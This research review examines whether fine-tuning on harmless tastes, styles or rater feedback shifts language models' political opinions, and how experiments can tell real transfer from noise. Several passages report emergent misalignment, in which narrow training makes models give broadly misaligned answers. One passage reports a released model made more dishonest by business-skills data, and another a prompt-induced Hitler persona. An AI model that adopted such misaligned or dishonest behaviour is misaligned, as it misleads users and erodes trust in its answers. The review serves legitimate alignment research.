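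Ali and colleagues also tested whether a group's influence spread to the quality it had not rated, and found no significant effect. This result is more informative for some group comparisons than for others. In another of their experiments, training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that quality by 0.083 and cut toxicity by about 0.15, so feedback on one quality can affect the other. The liberals' and conservatives' models differed in emotional awareness by 0.049, more than half of 0.083. If toxicity had shifted in the same proportion, it would have differed between these models by about 0.09, more than twice the difference the study detected between the women's and men's models.

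The test in the other direction, from toxicity ratings to emotional awareness, was much weaker. Training on toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068. If the effects scale proportionally, the toxicity gap of 0.035 between the women's and men's models would produce a difference of only about 0.01 in emotional awareness, probably too small for the study to detect. The results are therefore some evidence that a group's influence is limited to what it rated, but they do not cover opinions on unrelated subjects.

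Developers often use human feedback to train a reward model, which then scores answers during the language model's training. The reward model could pass its raters' opinions on to the language model. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes reward harmful stereotypes. But these opinions may not come from the raters, because reward models start from pretrained language models.

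Durmus and colleagues offer a more direct hint from a commercial developer, Anthropic. The human feedback for the model they tested came mainly from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. They expected the amount of training on this feedback to affect whose opinions the model resembled, and were surprised to find no strong effect. If raters' nationality passed easily into a model's opinions, more American feedback should have made the answers more American. But the developers also trained the model on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, which could have offset a modest effect of the raters.

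## Does training on a harmless stated preference or style change unrelated opinions?

Training on a harmless preference can change a model's unrelated opinions, and different tastes can move them in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 moved to the political right after training on 100 answers that favoured country music, and to the left after training on answers that favoured pop, indie and hip-hop. In several other experiments, narrow training changed a model's opinions without moving them towards those of any particular group.

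These cases fall between openly stated politics and signals hidden in numbers. The training data contains a stated taste or an obvious style, but not the opinions people associate with it. A reader could guess from the country-music answers how their author votes, but could not guess from a list of numbers that its author loves owls.

### What kind of person would write this?

The leading explanation is that training changes the character a model plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate a huge range of people and fictional characters, and that later training refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about that character. If one sort of person is much more likely than others to give the example's answer, training makes the assistant more like that sort of person, including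 in opinions the data doesn't cover.

Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this. Let $A$ and $B$ be two kinds of author, and suppose each response depends only on its prompt and its author. Then

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid\text{data})}{P(B\mid\text{data})} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(r_i\mid p_i,A)}{P(r_i\mid p_i,B)}$$

Suppose the odds that the speaker is a certain historical figure start at one to a million, and each answer is ten times as likely to come from that figure as from the ordinary assistant. After five answers the odds are one to ten, after six they are even, and after seven they are ten to one, so the new character can appear quite suddenly.

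Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, found that examples in a prompt can change a model's answers to unrelated questions without any fine-tuning. They filled the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B with harmless biographical answers that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border. After about six answers, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its score for acceptable answers to five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from 91 to 74. Berczi and colleagues accept that this is largely role-play, since the pattern in the prompt is easy to spot.

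Fine-tuning on less obvious data can produce a similar change, an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues named "weird generalization" in 2025. In the best-known case, which Marks and colleagues cite, a model trained to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Other datasets in that work produced effects such as a pro-Israel slant, according to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026).

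Some evidence for the explanation comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) compared models' internal activity before and after such training and found that a feature linked to a toxic persona controlled the effect most strongly. Persona inference would also explain why inoculation prompts work. Marks and colleagues point out that insecure code is no longer evidence of a malicious author when the user asked for it.

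Inference about the author may not fully explain the effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models only on third-person stories, which are not direct evidence about the assistant's character. The models still picked up traits from human characters who resembled the assistant. The paper describes this as a form of pattern matching.

Unlike subliminal learning through numbers, persona inference relies on associations that all large models learn from the same culture. Like readable preference pairs, the data should therefore affect students from many model families. The student acquires its own stereotype of the kind of person who would write such things, so the writer does not need to hold the opinions, and real members of the group may think differently.

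### Comparing opposite groups

Training two models on opposite groups' tastes helps to separate a group's influence from the side effects of fine-tuning. If the two models' scores on a political scale shift by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$, we can split the shifts into

$$\text{shared} = \frac{\Delta_A+\Delta_B}{2}, \qquad \text{opposed} = \frac{\Delta_A-\Delta_B}{2}$$

The shared part includes side effects that occur in both models. Only the opposed part can show that the data's source group matters, but with one training run per group, it also includes chance differences between runs.

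In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions about the model's favourite sports team, each answered with one team. One copy was trained on 98 examples with teams from coastal American states, and the other on 99 with teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

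The two models changed a lot in similar ways, and they did not clearly move apart in the expected direction. Terry asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions and measured the probability of each digit. Before training, the model put more than 95 per cent of the probability on a single digit for eight of the nine questions. Afterwards, both models spread their answers much more widely. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the base model almost always gave 9. Both also became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position, and of abortion, a liberal one.

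Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to express opinions at all, since the base model usually denies having any. The models may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain a rating of 1 for gay marriage, it once replied that marriage equality is a basic human right. A third model, trained on teams from all over the country, would have helped measure these side effects.

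The cue was also weak. Almost every example gave a different favourite team in answer to the same question, and no real fan has nearly a hundred favourites. Only the full list suggests a region, and each region has plenty of fans from both parties.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) used stronger cues and got the opposite result. Claude Opus 4 answered 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint, in dry academic prose that never mentioned parties or politicians. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set, and a judge model then scored its answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment, from 0 to 1. The table shows the average shifts from the original model. Positive numbers are shifts to the left. The last two columns apply the split above.

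| Model and training data | Right-leaning data | Left-leaning data | Shared | Opposed (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, academic economics | −0.186 | +0.168 | −0.009 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, business and finance advice | −0.135 | +0.131 | −0.002 | 0.133 |
| Gemma-3 12B, academic economics | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.025 | 0.065 |

In GPT-4.1, nearly all of the average shift was in the direction of the training data. The business advice, with only 62 examples on subjects such as portfolios and pricing, had almost as strong an effect as the academic answers. Judges from three other providers gave very similar scores, and so did a test with fixed answer options that needed no judge. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. The effect was smaller on an outside opinion survey, where the partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning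 training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training.

Economics is not a completely harmless subject, though, since people's views on taxes often go with their views on prisons. The music data is a better test, and it produced the same pattern of opposite shifts. But some of the music answers also hinted at values. For example, when asked what to play for children, the country fan recommended songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy".

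Graham and colleagues also compared a model trained to be a snobbish lover of classical music with one trained to be open to all kinds of music. Their opinions shifted less consistently, and the classical-music model moved to the left on the environment. This fits persona inference well, because a snobbish music professor is a recognisable type but not reliably conservative.

### Extreme answers are mostly a side effect

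The same models also gave some alarming answers. Graham and colleagues wrote 85 leading prompts to elicit hard-right views and 85 to elicit hard-left views, then had a judge score how extreme the answers were, from 0 to 1:

| Prompts | Original GPT-4.1 | After right-leaning economics | After left-leaning economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-right | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Hard-left | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

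Training on right-leaning economics made the model more willing to voice both hard-left and hard-right views, by about the same amount. On the hard-left prompts, the part of the increase shared by both datasets is 0.23, and the part on which the datasets have opposite effects is only 0.03. The model's ordinary political lean followed its training data, but much of its new willingness to voice extreme views came from a general loosening that either dataset could cause. Testing only the right-leaning model on hard-right prompts would have made the whole increase look ideological.

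In another of their tests, models trained on right-leaning economics became more likely to choose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" in questions about physical directions, and models trained on left-leaning economics became less likely to. Overall, models made right-coded choices 47 per cent of the time before training, 54 to 55 per cent after right-leaning training and 39 to 42 per cent after left-leaning training. Persona inference doesn't easily explain this, because a conservative economist has no reason to prefer clockwise to anticlockwise. Graham and colleagues think it may be a shallow association between words, so some of the spread to other subjects may also come from word associations rather than persona inference.

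### Trump's style and unpopular taste

Style alone can also shift political answers. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from a text on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace to sound like Donald Trump's tweets. A model labelled almost all of the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-wing than right-wing. After training on this text, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. The effect was smaller but still present when half of the training text kept its original wording.

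The authoritarian shift matches a common view of Trump, but the experiment didn't include an equally brash left-wing writer for comparison. Emphatic, boastful prose might make any model sound more authoritarian, whoever it imitates. GPT-4o-mini could also have left hidden traces in the text while imitating Trump, although the visible style is a simpler explanation for the shift.

Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* had a better control. Woodruff had noticed that misaligned models tended to like unpopular music, architecture and art, and tested whether training a model on unpopular tastes would make it misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4 helped to write a dataset of harmless answers in which the assistant expresses unpopular preferences in response to open questions about taste. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9 per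 cent of the standard test questions for emergent misalignment.

The control dataset expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and with the same force, and it caused notably less misalignment. The difference remained when the answers were longer and milder, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So the result depended on the tastes being unpopular. Merely learning to express a taste does not explain it, though it might explain the sports experiment's result.

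The figure of 15.9 per cent is less reliable than the comparison with the control. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that Qwen3-4B also scored as misaligned on the usual test after training on ordinary, benign datasets. It concludes from a manual check of the answers that the test overestimates the effect.

It is also unclear what the model learned. One reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or only contrarian, since belief in a flat Earth is unpopular too. The reader suggested testing it on unpopular but sensible views, such as doubting the advice to follow your passion when choosing a career. The model should keep such views if it is contrarian but drop them if it is evil.

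In either case, the change does not match the views of a real group. Nobody has shown that people who like accordion polka remixes want to harm others. If persona inference is right, the model has learned a stereotype that links bad taste with bad character, so training it to express bad taste also brings out bad character.

### Favouring users who share the model's tastes

A model can also learn to treat people differently according to their tastes, but this behaviour has mostly not carried over to other tastes and topics. In an experiment with Qwen3-14B, each training prompt gave the model a favourite fruit and mentioned a fruit that the user liked or disliked. The training answers agreed with the user's opinion on another subject if the user's taste matched the model's, and contradicted it if their tastes clashed. The model learned this rule from about 4,000 examples, half agreeing and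 half contradicting. The experimenters then replaced the fruits with film genres and asked about philosophy. Across three training runs, the trained model did not differ significantly from the original.

Training on an unbalanced dataset, in which three-quarters of the answers disagreed with the user, made the model agree less often with users whether or not they shared its tastes. Agreement fell from 83.5 to 69.0 per cent with those who did and from 72.0 to 67.0 per cent with those who did not. This looks like another general side effect, because the model had not learned the intended rule even on the training topics.

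In a second version, the model learned to help users who shared its tastes and to hedge with or refuse the others. Some of this behavior carried over to politics when the prompt said the model was a Democrat and the user was a Republican, but not when it only described the user in ways that correlate with being a Republican. The experimenters judged this by reading examples, so even the positive result is tentative.

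Unlike the others, this experiment taught the model a rule for comparing two people's tastes. Liking limes is not associated with any politics, and few recognisable characters would help only people who share their favourite fruit. The system prompt may also have limited the spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that how far a learned behaviour generalises depends on how the persona evoked in training compares with the model's default persona. An assistant with an "unwavering preference for lime" is an odd character, and its habits may not carry over well to another persona.

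### What makes a cue strong enough

The clearest positive results came from cues associated with one familiar kind of person. Country fans and free-market economists are political stereotypes, unlike a list of a hundred sports teams. Similarly, Berczi and colleagues found that biographical facts shifted models towards Hitler and several American presidents, but up to 90 prompt examples of German cities, Israeli dishes or old bird names had almost no effect.

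The last three datasets had worked in fine-tuning, so a weak cue can still matter if the model trains on it. Graham and colleagues also found that prompts had a weaker effect than training. Five examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics questions but, for the right-leaning data, little of the shift on other subjects. The gap may partly reflect the amount of data, since five examples are far fewer than the 200 used in training. A developer could use such prompts as a quick warning of which way a model might move, but a model that doesn't shift when prompted might still shift when trained.

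The political shifts weakened when Graham and colleagues rewrote the economics and music answers in a chatbot's usual voice. An answer that sounds like the ordinary assistant is weaker evidence of a new character. Adding an equal amount of generic training data also weakened the shifts, but unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still differed from the original in all ten political categories, while the right-leaning model differed in only two.

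Emergent misalignment also depends on distance from the training topic. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far test prompts were from the training prompts in the base model's internal activity. The trained model's answers tended to be less misaligned on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.731 across 12 settings. If harmless preferences behave the same way, an experiment that asks only about subjects far from the training topic could miss a real effect.

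How well the model learns the intended behaviour also affects the spread. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that, for a given pair of subjects, the two are related by approximately

$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $p$ is the rate of the behaviour on the training subject, $q$ is its rate on the other subject, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With invented values of $a=-1$ and $b=1$, raising $p$ from 50 to 84 per cent raises $q$ from 16 to 50 per cent. The slope stayed about the same across model families, sizes and common training settings, so gentler training reduced the spread only by teaching less of the intended behaviour too. Training only the last three layers could avoid this trade-off. The study examined behaviours such as unsafe advice and sycophancy, so the rule may not extend to musical taste.

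Readers can easily miss a cue that they could in principle notice. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. The researchers were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and a frontier language model was right 86 per cent of the time. The datasets came from a deliberate search for surprising effects, so the result is weak evidence of how common such data is. Ye and colleagues also report an accidental case, in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 was found after the model's release to have made it more dishonest.

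Harmless feedback from human raters could change a model's political opinions through persona inference, but only if the chosen answers suggest a recognisable kind of person. Preferences about recipes and travel probably suggest one less clearly than a stated love of country music does, which may be one reason for the null result with national cohorts. If raters' choices did evoke a stereotype, the model could move towards it even where the raters disagreed with it.

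## How can an experiment tell transfer from noise?

Researchers testing for hidden preferences can attribute a change in the student to transfer when it had another cause, or they can miss a preference that the student did acquire. Guarding against one error can make the other more likely. For example, trying many training settings helps to find a weak effect, but it also raises the odds that at least one setting will appear to show an effect by chance.

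### What can look like transfer

Without a control student, researchers can't distinguish transfer from the side effects of fine-tuning. Comparing one student with one control is still weak evidence, because the same training with another random seed can give a very different result. The confidence interval that Blank and colleagues reported for six students of a cat-loving teacher implies that individual students typically differed from the average by about 20 points.

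The seeds used in pretraining also affect a model's answers. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained each of five small Pythia models nine more times, changing only the seeds that set the initial weights and the data order. Versions of the same model usually had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models can therefore answer a survey differently even if their data came from the same people. Fine-tuned copies of one base model should agree more, since they share most of their training.

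Choosing the traits after seeing the results also produces false positives. If an experimenter tests 20 traits, none of which transfers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. To prevent this, the experimenter should fix the list before training any students and drop only traits that the teacher fails to show. The experimenter should also keep the test questions out of training and tuning. Tang and colleagues used one set of 50 prompts to train their teachers, another to choose among settings, and a third to measure transfer.

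A damaged student that repeats "dog" whatever the question can appear to have picked up its teacher's preference for dogs. Tang and colleagues tested their students on unrelated sentence openings such as "Two plus two is". The probability of the teacher's animal rose by only 1.8 points on average, a small fraction of the rise after openings about favourite animals.

The researchers also measured how well each student still predicted ordinary text. They called a student degraded if it did no better than a model based only on token frequencies. One of the five SGD students that learned to prefer dogs was degraded. But damage alone did not create a preference. Under full fine-tuning, AdamW at one learning rate harmed its students at least as much as SGD did, yet no preference transferred.

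### Comparing several traits at once

A confusion matrix tests several traits together. The experimenter trains one student for each trait and measures every student on every trait. In this invented example, the numbers are changes from the base model in percentage points:

| Student of a teacher that loves | Names owls | Names cats | Names wolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | **+8** | +12 | 0 |
| Cats | +2 | **+18** | 0 |
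| Wolves | +5 | +15 | **+9** |

The cat student names cats 18 points more often, but the owl student also names them 12 points more often, so most of the cat student's rise probably comes from training on numbers rather than from a transferred preference. The wolf student names cats more often than wolves, but it is the only student whose preference for wolves rose.

A simple model separates these effects. Let $y_{ij}$ be the change in trait $j$ for student $i$:

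$$y_{ij} = \mu + r_i + c_j + \gamma d_{ij} + \text{noise}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $r_i$ is how much student $i$ changed on everything, and $c_j$ is how much trait $j$ changed in all students. The term $d_{ij}$ is 1 when the trait is the one that the student's teacher had, and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ measures transfer. In a complete table, $\gamma$ is the average of the bold cells minus the average of the others:

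$$\gamma = \frac{8+18+9}{3} - \frac{12+0+2+0+5+15}{6} = 6.0$$

If a teacher's preference also strengthens similar traits, the other cells contain some real transfer and $\gamma$ comes out too low. Choosing unrelated traits reduces this problem.

Three traits are too few for a convincing test. There are only six ways to match three students with three teachers, so even a perfect pattern would come up by chance one time in six. With four traits the chance falls to one in 24, and with five to one in 120.

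Testing many answers from each student does not solve this. An experiment with 410-million-weight PolyPythia models trained three students, for traits related to business, politics and entertainment. The p-value was 0.0005 when calculated from the students' answers but 0.019 when calculated from their internal activity. The lower figure came from treating each answer as separate evidence, although all the answers came from the same three students.

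### Counting the students that beat every control

Searching through many settings creates a different problem. For each pair of base models, Tang and colleagues trained a student on numbers from each of ten teachers, plus one control student, under as many as 56 combinations of settings. Comparing the best student with the best control would be unfair, because there are ten times as many students as controls. Even if the teachers' preferences made no difference, the best result would come from a student rather than a control ten times out of eleven.

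Their permutation test allows for this. It first counts the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models. Then, for each combination of settings, it picks one of the 11 models at random, labels it the control, and counts again. After 20,000 reshufflings, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{20{,}000+1}$$

where $b$ is the number of reshufflings that gave a count at least as high as the real one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.00005.

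If all the models came from the same distribution, each student would have a 1 in 57 chance of beating all 56 controls, so about 10 of 560 students would do so by chance. Over the 48 combinations of model pair and animal in the group's largest comparison, chance would produce about 470 such students, but the actual count was 5,010.

The test gave no good evidence that the lion preference transferred between models that shared their data order but not their initialisation. In that case, 98 of 1,800 students beat every control, and chance alone would give a count that high nearly 6 per cent of the time (p = 0.057).

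Counting the best students can reveal an effect that appears with only a few settings, which an average might hide. But a positive result shows only that transfer occurs with at least one of the settings tried, not that ordinary settings would produce much of it.

The test also reshuffles each combination of settings separately, even though the same number lists appear in all of them. If the control lists happened to make dogs unusually unlikely, many students would beat the controls at once. This probably doesn't explain the main results, because where the researchers checked other animals, only the teacher's own animal gained noticeably. Still, a stricter test would move whole datasets between the groups.

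Tang and colleagues did use a stricter method to compare two types of model pair, but the test lacked statistical power despite the size of the experiment. In OLMo, transfer was about 8 points stronger when teacher and student shared a base model than when they shared only the pretraining corpus. Each group had 1,050 students but only three model pairs. Because the test permuted the six pairs, which can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, the two-sided p-value could not fall below 0.10, however large the difference.

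### What can hide transfer

Too little data can hide transfer, as Feng's full fine-tuning results showed. A badly chosen learning rate can hide it too. In Tang and colleagues' LoRA experiments, the best learning rate for SGD was several hundred times the best one for AdamW. Anyone who reused AdamW's rate for SGD would have concluded that SGD does not transfer preferences.

Measuring at the wrong time can hide transfer too. In one retrained Pythia model, only 11 per cent of the peak effect remained at the end of the student's training. Saving copies of the student during training avoids this, provided the experimenter either decides in advance which copy to use for the result or corrects for choosing among them afterwards.

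Sampled answers can also miss a preference that is already growing. In one of Lawrence Feng's full fine-tuning runs, on 500,000 number lists, the rate of "cat" answers stayed near zero for about a thousand steps and then rose suddenly, but the probability of "cat" had risen steadily from the start. Feng measured this probability by giving the model the beginning of an answer, such as "I would be a", and averaging the probability of "cat" as the next word over eight such openings.

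The likely reason for the gap is that Feng's sampled answers used truncated sampling. The program considered at most the 20 likeliest tokens at each position, and kept only as many of them as it needed to reach 80 per cent of the probability. It could never choose any other token. Suppose a model's probabilities for its favourite animal are as follows:

| | Dolphin | Panda | Owl | Cat | All others |
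|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 50% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| Later in training | 46% | 19% | 11% | 13% | 11% |

Earlier in training, "dolphin", "panda" and "owl" together reach 82 per cent, so the program drops "cat", and even a million samples would not include it. Later, "cat" overtakes "owl". "Dolphin", "panda" and "cat" together reach only 78 per cent, so the program keeps "owl" as well, which brings the total to 89 per cent. The probability of "cat" has roughly doubled, but its share of the sampled answers has risen from zero to 13/89, or about 15 per cent.

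Sampling without truncation would avoid the sudden jump, but it is still imprecise for rare answers. With 1,000 answers and a true rate of 1 per cent, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so a rise to 1.2 per cent would be too small to detect. Reading the probability directly from the model solves both problems, but the experiment still needs control students. A rise from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 may be real evidence of transfer without making any practical difference to users.

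### Models that were not what their labels said

A comparison can also fail because the models don't match their descriptions. For example, three PolyPythia models with 160 million weights turned out to have the same initialisation as the original model. Tang and colleagues discovered the error by comparing copies saved before and after the first training step.

Two independent sets of random weights, $a$ and $b$, have about the same length and are almost at right angles. The distance between them, relative to their length, should therefore be

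$$\frac{\|a-b\|}{\|a\|} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\|a\|^2+\|b\|^2}}{\|a\|} \approx \sqrt{2}$$

The copies from before the first step differed from the original by this amount. After the first step, the randomly initialised weights matched the original's exactly.

To check that the finished models came from the original's starting weights, the group looked at rows of the embedding matrix that correspond to no token in the data. Training only shrinks these rows, so they keep the direction they had in the starting weights. In the finished models, the rows pointed in almost exactly the same direction as they had after the first step.

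The three models were not exact copies of the original either. Adam, the optimizer, had kept a running average that included a gradient from the discarded weights, so the models' first real updates differed from the original's. By the end of pretraining, they were about as far from the original as models trained on the same data in a different order.

Transfer between these models and the original was much weaker than within the original. All four models had the same initialisation, but a researcher who trusted the labels would have wrongly attributed the weaker transfer to a difference in initialisation. Tang and colleagues' conclusions about initialisation don't have this problem because they pretrained new models for the comparison.

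The error affects at least one earlier conclusion. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each training example moves a model towards its final weights. It found very similar patterns across the three mislabelled models and somewhat more variation across models with different data orders, and concluded that data order may matter more than initialisation. The mislabelled models can't support this comparison, because their initialisation did not vary. The paper's main finding, that literature is more influential early in pretraining and science and technology later, does not depend on these models, because it also holds across other seeds and model sizes.

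Van der Wal and colleagues' main findings are safe because they come from models in which both initialisation and data order vary. The same is true of *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which used the original Pythia model with 410 million weights and nine versions of it in which both vary.

Two of those larger models, the 410-million-weight ones with seeds 3 and 4, also had unstable pretraining and lower accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found no other outliers in their whole collection. The experiment with business, politics and entertainment also tested whether the entertainment trait transferred between five seeds, and only seeds 3 and 4 showed much capacity to teach or learn it. If unstable pretraining had nothing to do with this, there would be a one in ten chance that the two seeds that stood out were the unstable ones. That is weak evidence, but enough to justify repeating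 the experiment without them.

### A design for testing human cohorts

*Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, the study of raters from four countries, had several of these weaknesses, including little data and a single training run per country. Its learning rate was also only 0.00005, a quarter of the rate Nief and colleagues used for number sequences, so the models may barely have changed. A better experiment would show whether a null result means there is no signal or only that the experiment could not detect one.

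An experiment could start with two groups of raters who differ strongly on one opinion, such as whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. Both groups would judge the same 60,000 pairs of answers to everyday questions, so the two datasets would differ only in the raters' choices. The raters would also state their own opinions, so the experiment would not need national survey averages. PRISM is too small for this because it has only 3,113 unguided conversations across all countries.

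Recruiting many raters would be better than asking each one for many choices. If each rater judges 50 pairs and choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, then 60,000 choices carry as much information as about 10,000 independent ones. With ten choices per rater, they carry as much as about 32,000.

The main experiment would cross these factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Base model | Three models from different families |
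| Number of pairs | 600, 6,000 and 30,000 |
| Selection | Random pairs, or those most relevant to the opinion |
| Labels | Cohort A, cohort B, and two shuffled cohorts |
| Seed | Five, each with a new draw of pairs and a new shuffle |

This makes 360 students. For the placebo, the researchers would create shuffled cohorts by randomly assigning whole raters to two groups, regardless of their original cohort. Shuffling individual choices instead would break up each rater's habits and make the placebo less noisy than the real cohorts.

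Logit-linear selection can create a preference even when the raters have none, so the researchers could select pairs without looking at the raters' choices. They could score each pair with a prompt that states the opinion, then keep the pairs with the largest scores in either direction. The opinion should matter most in these pairs, but the cohort's choices would still determine whether each pair favours or opposes it. If the scores follow a bell curve centred on zero, the top 1 per cent by size are on average 3.6 times as large as typical ones.

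The positive control would use the same pool but ignore the raters. The researchers would select pairs and choose responses that favour the opinion for one student, and do the opposite for another. They would remove any pairs that mention immigration or employment. Across all base models, sizes and seeds, this adds 90 students. The researchers should tune the learning rate and the length of training on these students alone, then use the same settings for the cohorts, so that they can't pick settings that happen to give the cohort result they hoped for.

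For each pair of students, the outcome would be

$$D = p_A - p_B$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the two students give to agreeing with the opinion, and cohort A is the one whose raters agree more. The researchers would read the probabilities directly and average them over many wordings and orders of the answer options. The base model's own opinion and any side effects common to both students cancel out, which avoids the flaw in the own-country measure. For the shuffled cohorts, $D$ should average zero, and its spread shows how large a difference chance can produce.

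Two further checks would make a failure easier to interpret. Each student should predict its own cohort's choices on new pairs better than the other cohort's student does. If it does not, it has not learned what distinguishes its raters. Each student should also still write coherent text.

### What each result would mean

| Positive control | Real cohorts compared with shuffled ones | Interpretation |
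|---|---|---|
| No effect | Any null result | The experiment could not have detected transfer under those conditions |
| Works | No difference, even with the most relevant pairs | Any cohort signal is too weak to detect at these sizes |
| Works | Difference only with the most relevant pairs | The choices contain a trace of the opinion, but ordinary data dilutes it too much |
| Works | Difference with random pairs, growing with their number | Raters' opinions transfer through ordinary neutral feedback |
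| Works | Difference with 600 pairs that disappears with more | Probably chance |
| Works | Difference in only one base model | Transfer may depend on the model, so others need testing |
| Works | Consistent difference in the wrong direction | The cohort affects the model, but does not pass on its opinion |

A consistent difference in the wrong direction could arise if the chosen answers evoke a stereotype that doesn't fit the raters.

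A null result would be most useful as an upper limit on the size of the effect. If the 95 per cent interval for $D$ ran from −0.5 to +0.5 points with 30,000 random pairs, a developer could reasonably ignore the effect for datasets of that size from similar raters. That result would not rule out an effect with a million pairs.

The positive control's signal is much stronger than anything a cohort is likely to produce, so its success does not show that the experiment can detect a weak signal. The researchers could mix the control pairs with random pairs, so that the control pairs make up 25, 5 or 1 per cent of the data, and find the smallest share that still has a measurable effect.

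If the real cohorts did differ, the researchers would next need to find out how the opinion transferred. One cohort might prefer longer or more formal answers, and a model that learns this style might then answer survey questions differently. To test this, the researchers could train new students on subsets in which both cohorts' chosen answers have the same average length, tone and format. If the difference disappeared, visible style would be the likely explanation, and a developer could look for it in the data.
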